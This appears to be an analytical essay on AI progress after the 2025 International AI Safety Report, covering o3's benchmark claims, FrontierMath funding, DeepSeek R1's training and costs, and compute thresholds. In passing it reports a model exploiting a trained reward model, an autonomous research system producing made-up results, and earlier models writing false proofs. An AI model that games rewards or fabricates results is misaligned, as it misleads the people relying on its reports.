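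The dollar figures are also uncertain, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another model, and it has changed that model twice. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave the cost of the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, $80 per million. One figure in its table, $66,772 for the same run, seems to be left over from the March prices. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900.

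Depending on the price list, a task cost about $20, $200 or $27 in the cheaper setting and about $3,400, $34,000 or $4,560 in the more expensive one. The ratio of compute between the settings does not depend on the prices, and ARC Prize published it on the day of the announcement, although it withheld the dollar cost of the more expensive setting. Bengio wrote only that inference scaling generally makes models more expensive to use. Ministers would have learned much more from reading that o3 used about 170 times the compute to score 12 more points.

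Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence. Even with 1,024 attempts, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, and he described these as straightforward for people.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The FrontierMath score came into question before the edition was published. Epoch AI had built the benchmark from new, unpublished problems so that the answers could not have been in models' training data. In January it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI, and that the acknowledgement appeared only on the day of the o3 broadcast. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to The Decoder they had not known who was behind the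 project. Fortune (2025) covered the dispute on 21 January, eight days before the UK government published the edition.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all except a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI was always free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

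None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. His caution seems right, because OpenAI owned the questions and most of the answers, and no outsider had repeated the result. The score might be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI score, although the two appear as equals in Bengio's chart.

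Two members of the International AI Safety Report's writing group, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, worked for Epoch AI, and Besiroglu apologised for the late disclosure. The report lists their employer. Bengio's note uses FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI's funding, which had been public since 20 December. There is no sign that either man contributed to the note. But the principles the UK government had published for the report include openness about sources and contributors' interests, and one more sentence under the chart would have provided it.

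### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result two days later. The model solved about 10% of the problems, less than half the December figure.

The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in the broadcast that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana called this a likely upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one on sale. It also pointed out that OpenAI's December results included a lower score, which roughly matches Epoch AI's. Candid.Technology adds that Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. OpenAI had therefore promoted a real score, but one that customers would not get. A score of 10% was still about five times the previous best.

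The ARC-AGI results fell too. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it often timed out, returning answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and getting 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. ARC Prize rightly kept that result off its leaderboard. The 82% figure greatly overstates the model's accuracy because the tasks that came back first were the easier ones. Counting unanswered tasks as failures gives 30%, which probably understates its accuracy because some of those failures reflect slow software.

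OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. It had less compute available for each question, it could also handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks, though its training data probably included some of them from the internet. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% is due to less compute and how much to the lack of direct training on the tasks. Both are plausible causes. If compute is the cause, a customer with more money could recover the December performance by paying for more of it, but if training is, the December score overstated how well o3 handled unfamiliar tasks in general.

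ARC Prize's logs also show that wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones, so a long chain of thought was often a sign that the model was stuck. On tasks that the medium and high settings both solved, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answer.

ARC Prize had meanwhile launched ARC-AGI-2, which used the same kind of grids but harder rules. In December, Chollet had thought o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of compute, and the released model scored under 3%.

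### How the note's claims hold up

Bengio's most general claim, that o3 was clearly stronger than earlier models, still holds. The released version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, 21 points above o1's best score, and independent testers also found it ahead on FrontierMath. The lead was smaller than the one shown in his chart, but still large by the standards of the field.

The later tests weaken the claim of a breakthrough more. The breakthrough did happen, and ARC Prize has not withdrawn the score. But the system that earned it had practised on the test's training tasks, ran at a cost few customers would have accepted, and never went on sale. It was fair to treat the score as a preview of what such models might soon do, but a reader who expected the same score from a product about to be released would have overestimated it by more than 20 points in April.

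Bengio claimed only that progress "may remain high or even accelerate", which does not rule out a slowdown. The o3 results supported this claim mainly through their timing, since o1-preview had come out just three months earlier. He also thought the results were a reason to study whether developers' own use of AI speeds up their work, which benchmark scores cannot show. The nearest thing to evidence of this on 20 December was a demonstration in which, according to Willison, OpenAI's staff had o3-mini write a script that tested o3-mini on science questions.

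Bengio was correct that there was no evidence of real-world effects, and there could hardly have been any, because o3 had not yet been released. His statement stayed nearly correct for some time. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, two days after the edition came out, according to the Center for AI Safety. The full model followed only in April. The urgent research that Bengio asked for "in the coming weeks and months" therefore had to begin with the small group of testers to whom OpenAI had given access.

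### From $4,560 to about fifty cents

Chollet expected costs to fall dramatically within months or years, and they did. In 2026, ARC Prize verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per task. It scored higher than both o3 runs, at a fiftieth of the cost of the cheaper run and about 1/8,800 of the cost of the more expensive one. Its cost was also a tenth of the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

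Not all of the fall in cost reflects better reasoning. The o3 costs are estimates based on another model's prices, while the 2026 figure is for a model on sale. ARC-AGI-1 is also an old test, and its public tasks could have entered developers' training data over the years. But even discounted by a factor of ten, the fall is very large. In January 2025, cost was the best reason to think the o3 result would have little practical importance, and within about a year that reason no longer applied.

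ARC Prize keeps replacing its tests as models catch up. It launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, with interactive environments in place of grids, when the best models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score near 100%. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% on the live page. ARC Prize's own assessment gave 99.9% with the model running in a particularly powerful set-up. In the standard set-up ARC Prize uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%. As in December 2024, progress was real and very fast, and the headline score depended heavily on the set-up in which the model ran.

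### How others read the note

Journalists liked the note, which had the newest and most quotable material in a document of about 300 pages. Jackson (2025) led with it in *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. She wrote that o3 "was assessed as part of" the report by 96 experts, and that o3's results confirm that more computing power improves performance. Both statements are too strong. The experts had finished writing before OpenAI announced o3, and Bengio relied on tests that others had run. He wrote only that the results "suggest" inference scaling "may help".

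The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the note accurately and highlighted Bengio's "candid admission" that he had been surprised. The main text left room for the view that AI would need new fundamental breakthroughs after 2030, but the firm went further and wondered whether the "chairman's postscript" meant that they had already happened. It also described o3 as released, which is an easy mistake to make because the chart shows o3 alongside models already on sale.

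Other readers treated the Chair's note separately from the rest of the report. *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025), in the Canadian newsletter Research Money, attributed each claim to Bengio by name. Knott's *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of slides for a university seminar in Wellington, gave the note a page headed "Stop press: o3", which was about as much emphasis as it warranted.

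### A personal note in a joint report

Bengio was entitled to add the note. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures, gives the Chair the final say on the report's content and wording. It also entitles the advisory panel to see a near-final version. Neither the note nor its footnotes show whether the panel saw the note, which carries no dissenting views. The note also fits badly with the report's disclaimer that the text does not represent the Chair's views, because the note's most striking sentence contains the words "including myself".

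His alternatives were worse. Without any mention of o3, the edition would have been visibly out of date on publication, in the chapter that ministers were most likely to read. Working o3 into the chapters would have required another full round of review, with a summit two weeks away. A separate note at the front, labelled as the Chair's, was quick to add and made clear that the experts had finished writing before the o3 results came out. With the footnotes, even someone who read only the key findings would learn that something had changed.

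The note has gaps that the review would probably have caught. The main text presents o1's scores alongside evidence against them, such as the *GSM-Symbolic* results on irrelevant sentences, and reports that experts disagree. The note includes caveats about the future but very few about o3's scores. A specialist reading it in January could have asked for three additions, all from public sources: that OpenAI had run all but one of the tests itself, that it had trained o3 on tasks from the remaining test, and that it had paid for FrontierMath. These would have taken perhaps sixty words and would not have changed Bengio's conclusions.

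When the same problem returned in 2025, the team published the first Key Update instead of another Chair's note. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced it that October in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, where they wrote that a single annual report could no longer keep up with the field. The update was meant to meet the standards of the full report, and it laid out the evidence at greater length than the Chair's two-page note.

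## DeepSeek's R1 and the cost of reasoning

In his note on o3, Bengio qualified his remark that inference scaling makes models more expensive to use. He pointed to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download, as a sign that researchers "are successfully working on lowering these costs". He didn't say in the note how much R1 cost to train or run.

Later reports in the series emphasized the method more than the price. In *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attributed many of the year's biggest gains to rewarding models for correct answers, which improved problem-solving without larger new datasets. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used R1 to illustrate how cheaply one model's skills can be transferred to another. They also wrote that AI had become substantially more affordable, and that people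 with few resources benefit most from open-weight models.

Training a reasoning model, answering a question with it and copying its skill into a smaller model have separate costs. R1 is useful evidence on all three because DeepSeek published far more about its methods than OpenAI had about o1.

### Rewarding answers above the average

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from V3-Base, a model with no training beyond pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into an experimental model, R1-Zero. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for good outputs, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make such outputs more likely.

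For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers, and a simple program checked them. For mathematics, the program compared the final result with the known answer, and for programming, it ran the code against tests. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model could also earn a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the question may have been easy. The algorithm therefore compares each answer with the others in its group:

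A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward, and A is its "advantage". Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pencil problem and gets 57, 47, 67 and 52. Only 57 is right, so the rewards, ignoring the one for format, are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the steps in the first answer more likely and the steps in the other three less likely.

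If three of the four answers had been right, each right one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, a third of what a right answer gets when it is the only right one in the group. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

This is why the method needs a good model to start from. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024. If it had that chance on every problem, a group of 16 answers would include at least one right answer about 93% of the time. For a model with a 0.1% chance, that probability would be under 2%, and nearly all the computing power would go into groups with no right answers for the model to learn from.

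The usual method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. It also avoids predicting the reward partway through a long chain of thought, which is difficult because the model may later reverse its early steps.

The checking program evaluates only the result, so a chain that reaches 57 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a correct one. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. For reasoning tasks, they also avoided trained reward models, which a model can learn to exploit. When they used such a model to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

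### How R1-Zero's answers grew

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a majority vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of MATH rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. They also describe an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often while rechecking its work.

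That account leaves out a change DeepSeek mentions elsewhere in the paper. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped. The big increases in the model's use of "wait" came after step 8,000. The model did learn to use the extra space productively, but the developers influenced the timing.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples and finished with more reinforcement learning. These stages added only two points on AIME, bringing the score to 79.8%, and R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. But the score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would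 like the answers, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Most of the mathematical skill therefore came from training with automatic checks, and the later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

R1 often writes "I" in its chains of thought because DeepSeek designed it to. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may make users trust the model more than they should.

The finished model was about as good as o1 at mathematics and contest programming. DeepSeek's table lists o1 at 79.2% on AIME 2024, half a point below R1, but OpenAI's chart in the o3 broadcast showed 83.3%, so these scores don't establish which model was better. o1 was clearly ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 47.0% against 30.1%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it could not easily access the model from China.

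### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek gave the cost of this training in the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its H800 chips.

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

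The total is low for a model that could compete with o1. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, and the largest cost missing from its table is the pre-training of that model. "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, 19 times the total in the R1 table.

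Even the sum of the two covers only the rental value of the final training runs. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments, the trial runs on a smaller model that Guo and colleagues mention, and any help DeepSeek got from its competitors' work. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they had not added them on purpose.

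The $294,000 figure is best read as the cost of repeating the last step, for a company that already has V3-Base, the recipe and 512 suitable chips. It is about 5% of what DeepSeek spent on V3. That is more than the 1% that Davidson and colleagues had found typical of older enhancements, but many companies and universities could still afford it.

### Copying the skill into smaller models

DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune six of other developers' open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems with chains of thought from an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek had checked nearly all of their answers. Guo and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

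Distillation is training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. It takes little compute because the student gets so much guidance. Reinforcement learning gives a model one or two rewards for an answer of several thousand tokens, whereas distillation gives the student every token of the teacher's answer as an example to imitate, so it doesn't have to find the solution by trial and error.

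The cost can be estimated from DeepSeek's data. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2.5 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

A chip like DeepSeek's can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the job takes around 1,400 chip-hours and costs about $3,000 at DeepSeek's rental price.

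Bengio and colleagues make the same point, but the six Qwen and Llama models would have illustrated it better than their example, DeepSeek-V3. They describe the model as a smaller student of R1, fine-tuned for about $10,000, and add that DeepSeek did not report V3's pre-training costs. But V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. DeepSeek's report on V3 does describe fine-tuning it on outputs from an early R1-type model for about that price, but it also gives the cost of pre-training, about $5.3 million.

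Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of an existing teacher model. It therefore cannot directly produce a model better than any before it, but it can quickly spread the abilities of the best models. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can also work on closed models, because it doesn't require the teacher's weights.

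Cheap copies also matter for safety, because downloaded weights do not necessarily come with safeguards. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects. In DeepSeek's online service, where a filter passes suspicious conversations to another model for review, 8.5% of the responses were unsafe. Without the filter, 25.2% were unsafe. The downloadable version of R1 does not include the filter, and Guo and colleagues advise companies that offer the model to build a similar one.

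### Tokens, answers and solved problems

DeepSeek launched R1 at $2.19 per million tokens of output, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. For two models with similar scores in mathematics, that is strong support for Bengio's remark about falling costs. But a price per token can be a poor guide to what users pay to get something done:

cost per solved problem = price per token × tokens per answer / share of answers that are right

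This example compares an ordinary model that costs $10 per million tokens and writes 500 tokens per answer with a reasoning model that costs $2 per million tokens and writes 6,000 tokens per answer, about the average for the mathematics examples in R1's fine-tuning data. The prices and the ordinary model's answer length are made up, but the success rates are the ones DeepSeek reports for GPT-4o and R1 on AIME 2024.

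| | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 6,000 |
| Cost per answer | 0.5 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Right answers | 9.3% | 79.8% |
| Cost per right answer | 5.4 cents | 1.5 cents |

The reasoning model costs a fifth as much as the ordinary model per token, more than twice as much per answer, and less than a third as much per right answer. On an easy question that both models nearly always get right, it would cost 2.4 times as much. The last row also assumes that someone can spot the wrong answers for free. If nobody can, the ordinary model's answers to hard problems are close to worthless.

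R1 writes more tokens for hard questions than for easy ones, which limits waste, but Guo and colleagues still saw it "overthinking" simple questions.

### Falling and rising prices

The best test of the Chair's remark covers the period from April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation of this form:

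log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is expressed on a logit scale, which stretches differences close to 0% and 100%. The constant c measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the best-value models, and only about half as fast for all models together.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and wrote longer chains of thought. Suppose the best model of one year costs $100 to run on a benchmark. A year later, a company that needs only the same score would pay $10 to $20, while one that wants the new best score would pay $300 to $1,800.

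Bengio was therefore right that inference scaling makes AI more expensive for customers who want the best models, and that researchers lower the cost for customers who need only what those models could already do. The fall in the price of ARC-AGI-1 tasks after o3 fits this pattern.

Other estimates of the decline vary widely. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that token prices may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at constant performance. Erol and colleagues (2025), who measured the cost of a correct answer, found a factor of 24.5 on a set of MATH problems but 3.23 on AIME 2024.

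Much of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers measured the price per token or per task. If the price per token falls fiftyfold while answers become six times longer, the price per task falls only about eightfold. Reasoning models, with their longer answers, became common in this period, so per-token prices exaggerate the savings. Cottier and colleagues also included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had far fewer models per benchmark.

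How fast prices fall also depends on the difficulty of the task. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Any single figure for the fall in AI prices hides this difference. Their figure for programming is the least certain because it is based on only 19 models.

Technical progress explains only part of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a price decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. Competition probably explains some of the rest, since prices dropped suddenly for closed models with mid-range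 GPQA scores but not for open models.

They also estimate how much of the progress came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. Spending contributed much less in mathematics and programming, and they suggest that reinforcement learning raised those scores without directly increasing the cost of inference. R1-Zero is a counterexample, because its answers became many times longer during this kind of training. A better explanation may be that reinforcement learning raised scores in those fields enough to outweigh the cost of longer answers.

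### Rules that count training compute

Two points in the second edition are relevant to rules based on training compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can become more capable after its development just by using more compute. They also expect that, at the upper end of current estimates, better algorithms could let developers reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. They write that regulators need to consider frameworks that can adapt to such changes.

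The second remark is an understatement by their own figures. They estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Over four years, a factor of 2 or 3 a year gives 16 to 81, which fits their range, but a factor of 6 gives about 1,300.

The best-known law of this type, the EU's AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

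R1 was probably well below that line. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours for R1 add about 0.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations if every chip ran at its full speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Even if less precise arithmetic doubled that speed, the total would be less than half the threshold. R1 could compete with o1 in mathematics, yet it would not have triggered the presumption.

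The count of training operations does not include the compute used to run a model after release. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score by nine points without any extra training. According to the estimate in Forethought's essay on inference scaling, a user who spends ten times as much compute on each answer could get performance from V3-Base's successors that would otherwise have required at least 10<sup>25</sup> more operations of pre-training.

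In the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that rapid growth in inference compute at deployment would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. He also expects some effects that would make governance easier. If a model needs a lot of compute for every answer to perform at its best, publishing or stealing its weights matters less, because few people can afford to run it at full strength. The first systems to match human abilities would also initially have less impact if each copy were very expensive to run.

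Ord is less sure what happens if developers use the extra inference during training, where they can train the next model on the current one's expensive answers. R1 is a small example. DeepSeek paid once to generate millions of long answers, then used them to train models that other people can run cheaply. The high cost of running the best models therefore gives only temporary protection, probably not for long, because the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

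There is still a good case for keeping the thresholds. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Capability tests are possible only once a model exists, and their results depend heavily on the set-up, as they did for o3. A threshold also doesn't have to measure danger precisely if it is used to decide which models deserve a closer look. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users.

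Training compute also remains a fair guide to which companies lead. According to the first Key Update, the four largest training runs up to then all produced models published in 2025, and the largest have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Gundlach and colleagues found that closed models mostly held the top scores on GPQA Diamond, while open models offered much of the best value at low and medium prices. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations should cover most of the companies that reach a new capability first.

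A training-compute threshold is much worse at covering later models than at covering the first to reach a given capability. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, with open weights and a published training method. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have covered R1, along with many less capable models. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer could train an equally good model below that threshold within two years.

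## The mathematics results of 2025 and what caused them

After R1, the rest of the industry adopted the same kind of training. By October 2025, all major general-purpose models went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to an essay by Bengio and colleagues. The first full edition, which had described reasoning models as a new development with uncertain effects, was badly out of date, and the second was not due until early 2026, so the team published the first Key Update on 15 October. In the press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), Bengio calls the update a bridge to the next full edition.

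Even a short report becomes outdated during review. According to the press release, the top score on a coding test rose from just over 60% to over 70% after the writers finished the text.

In the introduction to the update, Bengio and colleagues make its central claim, that training in step-by-step reasoning and inference-time enhancements "have primarily driven these advances, rather than simply training larger models". They word the claim differently elsewhere. In the summary of the capabilities chapter, they credit reinforcement learning alone, "as opposed to developers building larger models". In the main text, they attribute the gains "(in significant part)" to post-training and computing power during use, and write that pre-training remains important. According to the essay, the gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs".

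Someone who read only the summary would conclude that bigger models had stopped mattering. The main text does not support that conclusion and notes that the four largest models so far all came out in 2025.

### The evidence in the update

The update and the essay give these scores for the best models:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from over 100 fields | About 5% (start of 2025) | About 26% (August 2025) |
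| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | About 10% (start of 2025) | About 25% (October 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% (October 2025) |

Bengio and colleagues also report progress on AIME, without scores, and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The gain on FrontierMath depends on the baseline. Bengio's chart in January showed o3 at 25.2%, the figure OpenAI announced in December 2024. From that baseline, the best score did not improve in 2025. The 10% in the essay is close to what Epoch AI measured for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April. An independent score is the better baseline, but Bengio and colleagues should have said they had changed it.

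The update cites an analysis of Humanity's Last Exam by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the analysis's title, about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If so, a model that answered all of the chemistry and biology questions correctly would score only about 70% on them.

Most of the evidence on science concerns how much researchers use AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 153 human-computer interaction papers whose authors used AI to understand literature, generate ideas and analyse data. They also cite an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts, which found stylistic signs of AI in at least 13.5% of publications from 2024 and up to 40% in some disciplines. These figures are weak evidence about reasoning models. The first prominent one came out in September 2024, so older models probably account for most of the AI-assisted abstracts,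 and polishing an abstract takes little reasoning.

AI also helped scientists design experiments and write laboratory protocols in genetics, biomedicine and chemistry, but it did worse when it worked alone. One autonomous research system produced papers with shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasional made-up results. AI-generated research ideas also scored lower than human ideas that had led to publications.

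Bengio and colleagues interpret the mathematics scores cautiously, because benchmark problems have clear answers and established methods, while working mathematicians often have incomplete information and several reasonable approaches. Reasoning models' scores can also drop by as much as 65% when researchers rephrase the questions. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues add that "reasoning" refers only to observable changes in how models process information, not to human-like thought.

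### Five problems out of six

The best-known result in the update came from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and they write full proofs worth up to seven points each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a system that solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 35 was the minimum for a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

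| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An unreleased experimental model |
| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists hired by OpenAI |
| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Disclosed about inference compute | Several solutions explored in parallel | About 100 minutes of thinking, plus parallel computing |
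| Not disclosed | Amount of compute | Amount of compute |

The IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, state that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system behind them. OpenAI's three graders had to agree on every score. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* objected that outsiders could not verify the result because OpenAI had no plans to release the model, and recalled the gap between OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 and Epoch AI's. Outsiders cannot check how the model produced the proofs, but any competent mathematician can check the proofs themselves, since OpenAI published them.

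The advance over 2024 was large. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems for 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, Gemini worked from the official problems in ordinary language.

A time limit is a poor guide to how much computing power a model uses, because a company can run any number of chains of thought in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer said thinking time had grown about a thousandfold within a year, from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the team had also scaled up parallel computing, but would not go into detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* also notes that he did not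 share technical details.

OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu came closest to isolating the effect of inference compute. She told Scientific American that raising thinking time towards the end of the project "gave surprising gains" on an internal test, but she provided no numbers. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that the team also "threw a lot of compute" at the sixth problem, but the model still replied that it had no answer. Her colleague Alex Wei thinks such problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, need leaps of insight, while models are better at problems that need many small steps. The non-answer was still useful, because earlier models tended to write a convincing but false proof when they were stuck.

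The cause of Google DeepMind's result is no easier to identify. Luong and Lockhart list new reinforcement learning methods, parallel thinking, a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. They don't say whether Gemini could consult the solutions during the test or how much any of these additions contributed.

### Why mathematics suits verifiable rewards

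Reinforcement learning requires judging each of millions of answers. In mathematics, a program can often do this with very little compute by comparing the model's answer with a known one, as it did for R1. Mathematics also has plenty of problems at every level, from primary school to university, so developers can find the ones a model learns from, which are those it solves only some of the time.

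Olympiad proofs are harder to reward because the problem often states the conclusion. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One answer might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and add them to get 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Another might give only the examples 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and conclude that the statement is true. Only the first is a proof, but a program that compared conclusions would reward both.

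One way round this is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step. OpenAI chose ordinary language because it wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. Wei told Sequoia Capital that progress on "hard-to-verify tasks" had first excited the team. OpenAI hasn't explained how it rewarded the model on those tasks. Rewards for correct final answers, which Bengio and colleagues emphasise, therefore explain the better AIME scores well but the Olympiad proofs only partly.

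### How to separate the causes

A model's score can rise because of a better base model, reasoning training or more inference compute. To separate these effects, a researcher could take a small and a large base model from the same developer and give a copy of each reasoning training. The researcher could then test the two originals and the two trained copies at several levels of inference compute, on problems too new to be in the training data. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI published anything like this for its Olympiad system.

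*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports part of this experiment, done with open-weight models. It compares base models with copies trained with reinforcement learning, gives each multiple attempts per problem, and measures coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. The table shows coverage for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, before and after 150 steps of the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1.

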